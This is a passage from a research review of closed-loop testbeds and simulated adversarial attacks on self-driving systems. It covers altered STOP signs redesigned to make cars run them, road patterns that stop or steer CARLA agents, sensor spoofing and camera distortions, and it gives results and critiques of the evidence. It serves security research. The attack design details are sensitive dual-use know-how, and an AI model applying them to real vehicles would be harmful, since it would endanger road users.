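The runs add up quickly. Shen and colleagues tried out their platform on STOP-sign attacks with 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Ul Haq and colleagues needed half an hour per scenario in a different simulator. At that rate, running each combination once would take almost a day per attack.

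### Attack hardware, and the comparison with speech systems

Shen and colleagues explain the missing code differently from the missing tests. Attacks in security papers often need a physical device, such as a laser or a transmitter of false satellite signals, which cannot be uploaded. They support this explanation with the comparison in the table. Half of the security-conference papers on speech systems come with code, so security researchers are apparently willing to share. Nearly all the speech attacks use sound, which is easy to store in a file and test without special equipment.

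Their own numbers allow a partial check. If hardware were the whole explanation, papers without sensor attacks should come with code about as often as the speech papers, or 50% of the time. Leaving out the 12 papers on sensor attacks raises the share with code from 21% to only 27%. If each of the remaining 22 papers had a 50% chance of coming with code, there would be a less than 3% chance that six or fewer had it, so something other than sensor hardware must also keep the number of papers with code down.

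The difference between 1 of 12 and 6 of 22 could be due to chance. Distributing the seven releases at random over the 34 papers would give the sensor papers one or none about 20% of the time. The hardware explanation has more data behind it than most, but the data are few and leave much of the gap unexplained. Printed patterns and specially shaped objects, which account for many of the attacks outside the sensor group, exist as design files before anyone makes them.

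Hardware is also easier to share than this explanation implies. Shen and colleagues mention that after one group published the full details of its equipment for deceiving LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), other researchers reproduced the design and built on it. A testbed often doesn't need the device, because it can simulate the attack's effect. Several of the reviewed papers did this for their larger experiments, for instance by treating an attack on satellite positioning as a wrong position in the data.

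In these figures, open sharing is more common where no hardware is needed, at 50% for speech papers and 21% for driving papers in the same kind of conference. The rate for driving papers in vision and machine-learning conferences also exceeds 50%, and few of those papers involve sensor attacks, but those fields may expect code more than security conferences do. Software-only agents are the extreme case. AgentDojo, a public test environment for language-model agents that handle e-mail and other software tools, needs no vehicle, sensor or physics, so its tasks, attacks and scoring all fit into one code repository. It shows how easy sharing can be without hardware, but one example can't establish how often researchers share.

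### Secrecy, misuse and academic credit

Companies keep much of their testing private, which Shimanuki and colleagues attribute to competition. They also suspect that some of the 12 studies that name no simulator used proprietary tools. Even when a study's code is public, anyone who wants to rerun it needs a licence if it depends on commercial software. In the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 16 studies used the commercial simulator CarMaker and 13 used MATLAB/Simulink, compared with 45 that used the open-source simulator CARLA.

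Secrecy explains what open testbeds contain better than it explains why there are so few. Researchers can build and share a testbed without a carmaker's code, as CARLA and its leaderboard show, but the driving agents in it will then be research prototypes. Wong and colleagues state that, to the best of their knowledge, no deployed system uses any of the agents they attacked.

They mention this under ethics, as a reason to consider the harm from their work minimal. Researchers who attack a car that people can buy don't have that reassurance, and some may withhold code because it could help a real attacker. The reviews' counts don't measure this worry. The speech papers also describe attacks, and half of them come with code, which is evidence against the worry as a general explanation, though it could still matter for particular products.

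A lack of academic credit is another plausible explanation, with equally little evidence to support it. Researchers can publish a new attack, but usually can't publish the work of maintaining an old simulator interface. Tool and benchmark papers make up only 5% of the papers in the review by Shimanuki and colleagues, and 5% of those on autonomous systems in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues. These small shares would be expected if such work earned little credit, but also if it earned plenty and were merely difficult. A survey of researchers, or a comparison of citations and promotions, could distinguish between the two explanations.

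### Simulators and records that disappear

Some open material is no longer maintained. LGSVL, a driving simulator whose development ended in 2022, was the second most used in the review by Shimanuki and colleagues, with 12 of 110 studies against 21 for CARLA. Existing copies may still run, but anyone repeating one of those 12 studies has to get an unsupported program working or move the experiment to another simulator, where the result may differ. Shimanuki and colleagues say only that the end of development may affect LGSVL's future use, and they give no figures on abandoned projects.

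Work built on a simulator can also become outdated while the simulator is still being developed. Wong and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments on CARLA 0.9.10 because they used agents written for the first version of the CARLA leaderboard. The simulator has since reached version 0.9.16. Some of the earlier attacks they discuss targeted a driving model made for CARLA 0.8. Comparing old and new results requires either keeping several versions of the simulator or rewriting the agents.

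In 2025 the leaderboard moved to EvalAI, a website that hosts such competitions, and the records of how earlier agents had performed were lost, according to a footnote by Wong and colleagues. They could still analyse the code of the nine open agents, but a newcomer can no longer look up on the leaderboard how those agents ranked before anyone attacked them, or how they compared with entries whose code was never open. The agents' own papers may supply some of the missing scores. Someone would have to run the tests again to get the rest.

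These losses are well documented, but they happened too late to explain the scarcity that Shen and colleagues found in papers from 2017 to 2021. They are also small compared with the material that never became public. Lambertenghi and colleagues note one dead link among the 28 studies that report code, while another 188 studies report none.

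## What the released testbeds provide

PASS, the shared platform that Shen and colleagues present in their survey, has one of the best-documented designs among testbeds for attacks on driving software. The workshop paper *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presented a prototype that runs only in simulation, and the survey adds physical vehicles. The design separates the driving software, the simulated world, the attack and the scoring, so a tester can replace one without rebuilding the others.

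### The parts of PASS

The *driving software* can be a complete open-source system, such as Apollo or Autoware, or a chain of separate modules that the tester lists in a configuration file. With the modules, the tester can compare two object detectors by changing the detector's entry in the file and leaving the tracker, planner and controller as they are.

The *plant*, an engineering term for whatever a controller controls, is the vehicle and its surroundings. PASS mostly simulates it with SVL (the LGSVL of the previous section). Readable text files set the car's starting position and sensors, the road, and the other vehicles and pedestrians. Besides the 45 STOP-sign scenarios, the prototype came with almost 1,000 for traffic lights. A physical vehicle can replace the simulator, and the team has two, a converted Lincoln MKZ and a bare chassis the size of a car.

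The *bridge* carries sensor data from the plant to the driving software and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. A tester can attach a function to the bridge to alter messages in transit.

*Plug-ins* hold the attacks and defences, and there are three kinds:

- A physical-world plug-in loads a picture or a three-dimensional object into the simulated scene at any location.
- A sensor plug-in changes or checks the data on the bridge. It can replace the satellite position with a false one, or act as a defence that tests whether a signal is authentic.
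- An internal plug-in adds or replaces a module in the driving software. It can swap the detector for one with a hidden backdoor, or add a module that checks whether several sensors agree.

The *metrics* module collects measurements from all the other modules and calculates component-level results and system-level ones, including collisions, lane departures and trip delays.

The choice of plug-in also determines what a test can show. If a sensor plug-in writes a false position into the data, the tester learns how the car reacts to a successful attack on its satellite receiver. The test can't show whether an attacker's transmitter could produce that false position, because the plug-in inserts it directly.

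### A STOP-sign attack in PASS

An attack that hides a STOP sign from the detector passes through the platform as follows:

1. The tester generates the altered sign with a published attack method, before the drive begins.
2. The physical-world plug-in places the sign at the simulated junction, and the scenario file sets the speed, weather and light.
3. The simulator renders what the car's camera would see, and the bridge passes the image on unchanged.
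4. The image goes to the detector, whose answer passes through the tracker to the planner. In some configurations a fusion module also brings in map data.
5. The controller's commands go back over the bridge, the car moves, and the simulator renders the next image from the new position.
6. The metrics module records in which frames the detector missed the sign, whether the car stopped, and how far it went over the line.

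The altered sign is part of the scene, so it gets smaller with distance and darker at sunset like everything around it. This avoids the problem that *ALLUDE* describes with pasted patches.

Shen and colleagues used the platform to test three such attacks, most of which fooled the detector without making the car miss its stop. They report on the project's website that they could not reproduce one of the three, so they simulated it by drawing random detection failures at the rates given in the attack's own paper for each range of distances. The plug-in design allows this substitution, but the detector did not process an altered sign in that test.

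Outsiders have used PASS too. Hu and colleagues ran two hacking competitions on the prototype, in 2020 and 2021, with more than 100 teams. In one task, teams designed a picture for the side of a truck and scored only if the simulated car crashed into the truck. The competitions are good evidence that people who did not build the platform can test attacks on it. Afterwards, Shen and colleagues asked the five winning teams, which were the most likely to have coped with the platform, for their opinion. All five called it helpful, and two suggested offering it as an online service because it needs a lot of computing power.

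### Whether PASS came out, and whether it still runs

Both papers promise to release the platform in full. In November 2025, more than three years later, the project's website still listed the code as "available soon" and gave access only to invited collaborators, who had to apply by e-mail. The group's GitHub account seems to contain a public repository named "pass-2022". It may hold some or all of PASS, but the official page did not direct visitors to it.

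PASS runs on SVL, a simulator that LG stopped developing on 1 January 2022, almost four months before Hu and colleagues presented their paper. LG left the source code on GitHub and allowed others to modify and share it for non-commercial purposes. But the last version needs an LG cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start a simulation, and LG promised to keep that service running only until the end of June 2022. LG did not plan to release the service's code.

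The service later failed. In a GitHub thread titled *Cloud Service don't work*, one user said they had lost access in the middle of a master's thesis. Another had finished the simulations but cleared the local copies of the files, and was considering switching to a different simulator.

A volunteer project, *SORA SVL*, replaces the cloud service with a server that runs on the user's own computer. Users download the maps and vehicles from a shared folder, some of them one file at a time, and change the simulator's settings to connect to the local server. SVL can therefore still run, but no one has publicly reported running all of PASS this way, including its plug-ins and scenarios.

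Some of the group's work has since shifted to Autoware. According to the Autoware Foundation's progress report *Advancing Software Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), is building on PASS to generate adversarial scenarios for Autoware in CARLA. Open software already connects CARLA to Autoware, so other groups could repeat at least that part of the work. The report also mentions a workshop at UCI in March 2025, three years after PASS, where researchers from several institutions, including some of the people behind PASS, returned to the question of what a shared test platform would need, this time a cloud-based one.

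Funding may be part of the reason, though this is a guess. The US National Science Foundation funded a UCI-led project for a security testing platform for connected and automated vehicles. CPS-VO's *SaTC* lists the project as running from October 2019 to September 2023. A grant like this pays for building a platform, but someone has to find other money to maintain it.

### MetAdv: more attacks, physical cars and human drivers

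*MetAdv* has a broader scope than PASS. It runs on CARLA 0.9.15 and has three layers. The top layer gives the tester one programming interface for choosing attacks and controlling the test. The middle layer sets up the scenario in the simulator, moves the vehicles and produces the sensor data. The bottom layer passes control commands from the simulation to a physical vehicle, which drives in a physical copy of the scene.

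The platform can turn a harmless scene into a dangerous one by using a language model to select a road user whose behaviour could endanger the car. It then adds background vehicles on paths that make a collision more likely. The tester can also run an attack in this scenario, choosing from 23 digital attacks, which make small changes to the raw sensor data, and 10 physical attacks, which put a camouflage pattern on an object.

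The physical attacks use two renderers. A differentiable renderer draws the object, so an optimiser can calculate how each change in the object's pattern affects the image and adjust the pattern accordingly. CARLA's ordinary renderer supplies the background. This combination allows optimisation in CARLA, which doesn't support it on its own. However, the object could visibly mismatch its surroundings, and the paper doesn't report how well the two images fit together.

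The platform includes 10 perception models, five agents trained by reinforcement learning, four end-to-end models and three based on language models. It also lists two small laboratory vehicles and five commercial cars, from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPENG and Luxeed. A tester can put a camouflaged object in front of a commercial car, but changing its raw sensor data would require access that manufacturers don't normally give. The 23 digital attacks therefore probably apply to the research models and not to the commercial cars.

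The platform's most unusual feature is its human participants, who sit in a driving simulator or a physical vehicle while it records their brain activity and eye movements. They can interrupt the automated system, and in the vehicle the platform logs each takeover. *MetAdv* proposes to judge robustness by comparing how often drivers take over. But nervous drivers intervene sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, so the number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car. A fair comparison would need the same drivers to drive the same route with and without an attack.

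All of this comes from a three-page demonstration paper that links to a demonstration site but no code, and describes no defences. It reports no measured results, so it shows what such a platform might contain but not how well the parts work together.

### Testbeds that stop at the detector

Several tools use an interactive simulator without testing the closed loop. *Demo* (Lan, Choong and colleagues, 2024) presents CARLA-A3, a toolkit for malicious traffic signs. Its five modules set the weather, generate an attack pattern, put it on the sign, run an object detector and calculate a score. The demonstration compares patterns from four attack methods and repeats a STOP-sign scene in different weather. The score measures only the detector, so the toolkit cannot show whether a car would have stopped.

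CARLA-GeAR, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), uses CARLA to generate datasets of images with adversarial patches on billboards and trucks. A tester then runs vision models on those images, so the benchmark is static rather than interactive. CARLA also supplies the correct labels automatically, which is an advantage. The developers released the tool and also used the images to compare some defences, which few of the other projects here do.

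*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) connects three simulators: CARLA for the street and the sensors, SUMO for the traffic, and Artery for the radio messages that vehicles exchange. Artery sets the simulation clock, and the other two advance in step with it. The framework can alter LiDAR data, send false satellite positions, and create "ghost" vehicles that report positions where no vehicle exists. However, the experiment contains less of a loop than the title suggests.

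For the experiment, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues recorded 3,000 LiDAR frames in CARLA, five minutes of driving, and tested one detector on them. They report how much of the detector's usual accuracy remained under each attack:

- about 73% after moving the measured points by up to 10 cm
- 78% after adding 300 false points
- 92% after removing the 1% of points that mattered most to the detector

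No car reacted to any of these errors. The framework can send its data to external driving software through ROS 2, which would allow a closed loop, but the published procedure ends with a dataset and has no step in which the software sends a driving command back.

*ALLUDE* (from July 2026) also reports a detector score. It offers 5,400 combinations of test settings and tests a limited sample chosen to cover the range of each setting. Its most reusable contribution may be a set of scenes and objects. CARLA depends on one particular version of the Unreal Engine, the game software that draws its images, and modifying its objects requires a slow installation from source. *ALLUDE* provides these objects for a recent version of the engine, without the dependence on CARLA's own software. A tester who wants to run a CARLA driving agent among them would therefore presumably have to build a new connection.

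Simutack, a 2023 framework by Finkenzeller and colleagues, simulates attacks on connected vehicles. According to Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, it is open source and covers various routes of attack, but it does not include attacks on LiDAR or connect to ROS 2.

### Ready-made agents and dangerous traffic

A closed-loop test needs a complete driving agent, and these have become easier to obtain. *PCLA* (2025) packages nine pretrained agents from the CARLA Leaderboard in a public Python framework. A tester can use any of them to drive a vehicle in their own scenario without the Leaderboard's code, and can switch agents without changing CARLA versions. This addresses the problem that restricted Wong and colleagues to CARLA 0.9.10. An agent may still drive differently in a newer version than in the one it was trained on, because the images look different, so a tester should first measure how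 well it drives without any attack.

PCLA supplies the agents, and the tester has to add the attacks and the scoring. SafeBench (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on the scenarios. It generates dangerous traffic situations in CARLA and measures how driving agents trained by reinforcement learning handle them. The code is public and the testing is closed-loop. The attacks consist of other road users' behaviour, which is a different problem from a sticker that fools the camera.

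Well-known research models are harder to obtain in a form that can drive in a simulator. *nuCarla* (2025), a dataset for training perception models in CARLA, reports that two much-cited end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD-v2, have published closed-loop results but no public code for those tests. Bench2Drive, a benchmark with a large CARLA dataset, filled part of this gap with pretrained models based on UniAD and on VAD, the predecessor of VAD-v2. According to *nuCarla*, these models completed only 36 and 33 of 220 short routes (16.36% and 15.00%).

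An agent this weak is a poor subject for a robustness test. The better of the two fails on 184 routes without an attack, so an attack can cause new failures only on the remaining 36. Even an attack that made the agent fail everywhere would lower its success rate by just 16 percentage points, while the same outcome for an agent that normally completes 90% of its routes would be a drop of 90 points.

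### Worlds built from recordings, and reinforcement learning

Graphic artists made CARLA's streets, but some newer simulators start from recordings of physical drives. HUGSIM, by Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from camera footage and can render it from positions the original car never visited. When the tested agent steers left, the next image shows the street from further left. AlpaSim, which NVIDIA released in 2025, also runs closed-loop tests in scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. Both are open source.

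Simulators built from recorded drives produce images that look more like those of a physical camera, but the rendering usually gets worse the further the car strays from the recorded route. This matters for testing robustness because a successful attack tends to push the car off its usual path. Adversarial stickers are also awkward to add because they have to match the light and shadows in the recording.

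*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) uses MetaDrive, a lightweight traffic simulator, to calculate how vehicles move, and a neural network to turn the result into realistic camera images. The tested model plans a path from these images, and MetaDrive carries it out. Each test has two runs. The platform records the first, then selects a dangerous but physically possible path for a nearby vehicle to follow in the second. If the tested car drives differently in the second run, the chosen path may no longer be dangerous. Errors in the generated images could also cause failures, so a tester would have to check the images before attributing a failure to the driving model.

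Outside driving, Robust Gymnasium, by Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), provides more than 60 tasks for reinforcement learning, many of them simulated robots. It can disturb what the agent observes, the action it takes and the way the environment responds. In the notation of the first section, with $\delta_t$ for the disturbance of the observation, $\eta_t$ for that of the action and $T'$ for the altered physics, the loop becomes

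$$a_t = \pi(o_1+\delta_1,\dots,o_t+\delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T'(s_t,\,a_t+\eta_t).$$

It can also falsify the reward, the signal from which the agent learns. The points of attack are roughly the same as in PASS, but there are no cameras or traffic to simulate. The code is public, and a test takes much less computation than one in a city simulator. Robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions have their own benchmarks, and many reuse the tasks of LIBERO.

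### Were the claims of absence true?

Many of these papers justify their platform by claiming that no earlier one exists. Whether that is true depends mostly on how narrow the claim is.

In early 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that existing closed-loop test methods addressed safety and did not model an attacker. That was probably fair. SafeBench appeared later that year, as did ANTI-CARLA, which searches for test cases that make a driving system fail.

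Lan and colleagues noted a lack of open tools for testing detectors against adversarial traffic signs in realistic simulation and varied weather. CARLA-GeAR already covered patches in CARLA, but on billboards and trucks. Lan and colleagues' claim was narrow enough that it may well have been true. *PCLA* similarly claims only to be the first infrastructure for running various agents in arbitrary CARLA scenarios. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues acknowledge Simutack and ANTI-CARLA and claim only a new combination of features.

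*MetAdv* makes the broadest and weakest claim, that the field lacks a unified, interactive and dynamic platform and that existing studies often keep to isolated, static environments. It cites MetaDrive and SafeBench as examples. Both are interactive, since the agent's actions change what happens next, and *Driving in Corner Case* uses MetaDrive to close its loop. Neither covers the whole range from sensor attacks to physical cars, though.

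PASS has much the same purpose as CARLA-A3, MetAdv and the integrated framework, but none of the papers on those three cites it, possibly because outsiders couldn't download it. None of the three papers links to its own code. Some of that code may be online elsewhere, but a newcomer who reads all four papers would find no confirmed download for any of the shared platforms they describe.

### The testbeds side by side

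In the table, "not found" means that no public source confirmed the feature, though it may still exist. The year after "not found" in the third column is when the main publication appeared.

| Testbed | Code available | Last update | Closed loop | Real time | Attacks included | Defences included | Hardware interface | Physical validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | Invited collaborators; contents of a public repository unconfirmed | not found (2022) | yes | not found | yes, three kinds of plug-in | interface for them | two research vehicles | detector results for one STOP-sign attack |
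| *MetAdv* | not found | not found (2025) | yes, as described | claimed | 23 digital, 10 physical | not found | laboratory and commercial vehicles | no results published |
| SafeBench | yes | not found (2022) | yes | not found | dangerous traffic | not found | not found | not found |
| CARLA-GeAR | yes | not found (2022) | no | does not apply | patches | some tested | no | not found |
| CARLA-A3 | not found | not found (2024) | no, scores a detector | not found | four methods shown | planned | not found | not found |
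| Simutack | described as open source | not found (2023) | not found | not found | yes, none on LiDAR | not found | not found | not found |
| Integrated framework | described as open source, no link | not found (2025) | possible, not shown | not found | LiDAR, radio messages, satellite position | not found | ROS 2 messages | not found |
| *PCLA* | yes | not found (2025) | yes | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
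| *ALLUDE* | scenes and objects | not found (2026) | no, scores a detector | not found | patterns on objects | not found | not found | not found |
| *Driving in Corner Case* | not found | not found (2025) | yes | not found | dangerous traffic | not found | not found | not found |
| HUGSIM | yes | not found (2024) | yes | claimed | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| AlpaSim | yes | not found (2025) | yes | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
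| Robust Gymnasium | yes | not found (2025) | yes | not found | observation, action, reward, environment | not found | not found | not found |

Closed-loop simulators with public code are fairly common. There are also general development platforms, such as *AVstack*, a reconfigurable platform for building driving systems released by Hallyburton, Zhang and Pajic (2023). Open software exists for physical cars too. *RoboCar* (2024) describes a research-vehicle platform, available under the permissive MIT licence, that its developers have tested on public roads in Luxembourg City. The platform shows that a hardware interface can be public, although it was not built for testing attacks.

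The testbeds provide fewer defences than attacks. The CARLA-GeAR paper tests some defences on static images, and PASS has an interface for them, but no testbed in the table has a confirmed public set of defences that run inside a closed loop. This limits what researchers can learn about adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence and must be tested with that defence in place.

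Public, working testbeds rarely combine a complete driving agent, a library of sensor or sticker attacks and defences, and a connection to physical hardware. The designs of PASS and MetAdv come closest, but neither has a confirmed full release. A group starting today could build part of such a testbed by running PCLA's agents in CARLA, placing published attack patterns in the scene and writing its own scoring. It would still have to add the defences and the hardware connection, which make up much of the work that PASS was meant to save other groups.

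## Attacks on complete driving agents in simulation

Several groups have attacked complete driving systems in simulation and recorded what the car did. In some experiments, the car stopped at a STOP sign even though its detector missed the sign in most frames. In others, the car crashed when the researchers distorted its camera images only about twice a second.

### Altered STOP signs

In 2022 Shen and colleagues used their platform PASS to test three published attacks that hide a STOP sign from the detector. They ran each attack at five speeds, in three lighting and three weather conditions, the 45 combinations mentioned earlier. All three attacks worked well on single frames, but two reportedly never made the car run the sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

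The tracker probably accounts for most of the difference, because it keeps tracking an object through consecutive missed frames. The exception at 10 mph fits the earlier braking example, in which an attack that works only at close range can succeed against a slow car but not a faster one.

This was a demonstration of the platform. A year later, Wang and colleagues, from the same research group, examined the question more thoroughly. They combined three published attacks with four detectors, in five pairings, and drove the simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the most common speeds on roads with STOP signs. They tested each pairing ten times at each speed, from different starting positions. The car never ran the sign, although the average miss rate in four of the five pairings was between 41% and 71%.

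The fifth pairing can't be used to judge the rest of the car, because the attack had already failed at the detector, with a miss rate of 5.2%. None of the attacks' inventors could provide the original code, so the researchers rebuilt two attacks themselves and used the inventors' sign images for the third. Those images may not have suited a detector with different trained weights. One of the rebuilt attacks closely matched its original, with a success rate of 61.0% compared with the published 63.5%.

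The other four attacks failed because the tracker had picked up the sign before the car needed to brake. For example, YOLO v3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before the braking point at 30 mph.

### Attacks designed around the car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to take the car into account. First, they weighted the sizes at which the sign appears by how often an approaching car would see them, whereas the earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so if a car approaches at constant speed, doubling the sign's apparent size leaves about a quarter as many images near that size. Second, they concentrated on the stretch of road between the point where the sign first becomes detectable and the point where the car must brake.

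| Detector | Speed | Runs with a violation, original attack | Runs with a violation, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The two changes together raised the average from zero to about 70%, compared with 20% for the first alone and 28% for the second alone. The 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph also required a further adjustment to the pattern, without which the car always stopped.

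The single-image score changed much less than the car's behaviour. For YOLO v5, the average miss rate over all distances rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while the share of runs with a violation at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. The miss rate within the critical stretch more than doubled, from 26.6% to 57.4%.

These results omit YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues included only cases in which the car always obeyed an unaltered sign, so it presumably ran some unaltered signs in the missing cases. That would fit the older detectors' short range but is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, for which the paper lists no violations with unaltered signs at any of the three speeds.

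Whether the original attacks failed also depended on how hard the car could brake. In a test at 35 mph with YOLO v5, Wang and colleagues tried three tracker settings and two rates of deceleration. The original attack never caused a violation at 6 m/s², but it did in up to half of the runs at 3.4 m/s². Averaged over all six combinations, the original attack succeeded 18% of the time and the redesigned one 98%.

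The attack may not have caused all of the violations at the gentler braking rate. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph needs 36 m to stop, but YOLO v5 detected even the unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, and in none beyond 40 m. The paper gives no violation rate for unaltered signs under these settings, so it doesn't show how many of the violations the attack caused.

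In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested a previously published T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector. Without any redesign, it led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and in every run with YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The redesigned version reached 82%. The paper again gives no figure for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, but the claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system clearly applies only to the STOP signs.

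### Three leaderboard agents at Carnegie Mellon

The STOP-sign studies used modular systems. In November 2025, Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three public agents from the CARLA Leaderboard that have no separate sign detector. Their models turn camera images into control commands or waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next moments. A conventional feedback controller then turns the waypoints into steering and throttle.

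The attacker in this study knows the weights of the image-processing model but has no access to the other sensors, the controller or the agent's rules. They can put a printed pattern on a road, sign or building but cannot change it afterwards. The pattern can be conspicuous because the study assumes that nobody in the car is watching the road.

The tests took place at two locations in a simulated town, a straight road and a right-hand turn. With no pattern present, all three agents passed both locations without an infraction, so any failure under attack is new. The researchers fitted each pattern to the agent, goal and location.

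**Stopping.** The first goal was to make the car stop for no reason on the straight road. For TCP, Wong and colleagues compared four conditions:

- no pattern
- a pattern of random noise
- a pattern optimised without correcting for how colours look in the simulator
- a pattern optimised with that correction

Only the last one stopped the car, and three repeats gave the same result. Corrected patterns also stopped NEAT and Rails, and all three agents failed to complete their routes.

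The simulator made the attack somewhat easier. Wong and colleagues first tried to model how CARLA's daylight affected the pattern's colours, but eventually switched off the lighting on the pattern so that its colours stayed nearly the same in any sunlight, which isn't possible with a printed sheet on a road. The uncorrected pattern failed, which shows how much the attack depends on accurate colours, so the attack might well fail on a physical road at a different time of day.

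Three identical outcomes are also weak evidence about how often the attack works. Even if the runs were independent, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The runs probably were not independent, because they repeated one scenario in a simulator, and all three used the same stretch of road.

**Steering.** The second goal was to make the car leave its lane, by turning left into oncoming traffic on the straight road or by missing the right-hand turn. At first every attempt failed, although the patterns did change the model's output. On the straight road, TCP's waypoints pointed left, but the agent did not steer left.

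A rule in both TCP and NEAT explains this. The competition gives these agents a series of target points along the route. If the waypoints lead too far away from the next target, the agent ignores them and uses its satellite position to steer towards the target. To test this, Wong and colleagues removed the pattern's influence and manually set the model's aim to a constant left turn. The car still stayed in its lane. They then switched the rules off.

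| Test | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Steering pattern, agent unchanged | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Steering pattern, rules off | leaves lane | still makes the turn |
| Aim set by hand, rules on | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Aim set by hand, rules off | leaves lane | leaves lane |

Wong and colleagues also checked all the leaderboard routes in the town. In at least 30% of locations, the satellite rule alone makes it impossible to steer TCP off course in this way. The analysis does not rule it out in the other locations.

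The study gives no steering results for Rails. Rails outputs control commands directly and takes no satellite targets as input, so it probably lacks the rule that protected the other two. An attack on Rails would therefore have been a good test of whether that rule explains their robustness.

The rule doesn't help against a stopping attack because it only checks direction. A route sets the car's direction, but the car may have to stop anywhere along it, for instance if a child runs into the road. An agent that overrode its model's braking commands would be dangerous in ordinary traffic.

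### Attacks that changed the car's path

An older experiment shows what can happen when a steering system has no route to check. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) targeted the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that people can install in their own cars. This function uses the lane lines to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The attack used a road patch that resembles dirt to steer the car out of the lane. It succeeded in more than 97.5% of 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, in less than a second on average. In simulations with the actual control software, the car crashed every time, even with automatic emergency braking.

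The design of this attack accounted for how every change in steering alters the next camera image. Wong and colleagues list the paper among those that attack only individual models, but this understates its scope, since the collision tests covered the whole control loop.

#### Distorted camera images

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests two stronger agents, Transfuser and InterFuser, which combine cameras with LiDAR. The attacker cannot query the agents or see their weights. The paper simulates three disturbances, which affect only the camera images. The first is blur, which an attacker could cause by directing sound at the camera's stabiliser. The second adds small changes that make object detectors report things that aren't there. The third imitates electromagnetic interference, which produces coloured stripes.

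Both agents drove one 1,130 m route through dense traffic in CARLA. The simulator produced 20 images a second, and the disturbance affected every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image. The table gives the Driving Score, where 100 is perfect.

| Agent | Disturbance | Every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser (100 undisturbed) | Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| | Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
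| | Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| | Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 |
| | Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 |
| | Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| InterFuser (74.2 undisturbed) | Blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| | Ghost objects, weaker | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| | Ghost objects, stronger | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| | Stripes, low | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| | Stripes, medium | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| | Stripes, high | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

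The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 99%, covers two different failures of Transfuser. Under continuous blur, the agent hit something 11 times, ran three red lights and got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. Under continuous heavy stripes, it got stuck after about 3 m. The first failure is much more dangerous for other people, although the two scores are nearly the same.

Many of the other numbers are too erratic to interpret individually. Transfuser drove perfectly with heavy stripes on every fourth image, but scored 21.6 with stripes on only every eleventh. InterFuser did better in three of its 18 disturbed runs than in its undisturbed run. In the undisturbed run, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time with a quarter of the route left.

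Each cell apparently comes from a single run, and the scoring magnifies the effect of chance. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a score of 100 falls to 60 after one collision, 36 after two and 21.6 after three. A small change in steering can put the car in a different place when another vehicle crosses its path. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes happen to cover something important. That may be true, but distinguishing it from luck in traffic would require repeated runs.

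Some findings are clear despite this. Continuous blur ruined both agents' driving, and Transfuser scored below its undisturbed result in 16 of 18 conditions. InterFuser's score usually fell less. Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which limits the final commands, but the two agents also differ in other ways.

They also built a detector for the three disturbances. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from a route not used in training. They did not connect it to a driving agent, and they assumed the attacker does not know the detector exists.

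#### Hostile traffic

The drop in performance was also large when *Driving in Corner Case* tested the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD in December 2025. A prediction model trained on recorded traffic supplies up to 32 possible paths for a nearby vehicle, and the platform picks the path $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$\text{score}(\tau) = p(\tau)\cdot c(\tau)^{w_c}\cdot e^{-w_r r(\tau)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the path according to the prediction model, $c$ is larger the earlier the path would lead to a collision, $r$ measures how jerky the motion is, and the two $w$ are weights.

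Over 500 traffic segments from recorded drives, the results were as follows. All values lie between 0 and 1.

| Measure | UniAD, ordinary traffic | UniAD, hostile traffic | VAD, ordinary traffic | VAD, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |
| Share of segments completed | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |
| Avoidance of collisions | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
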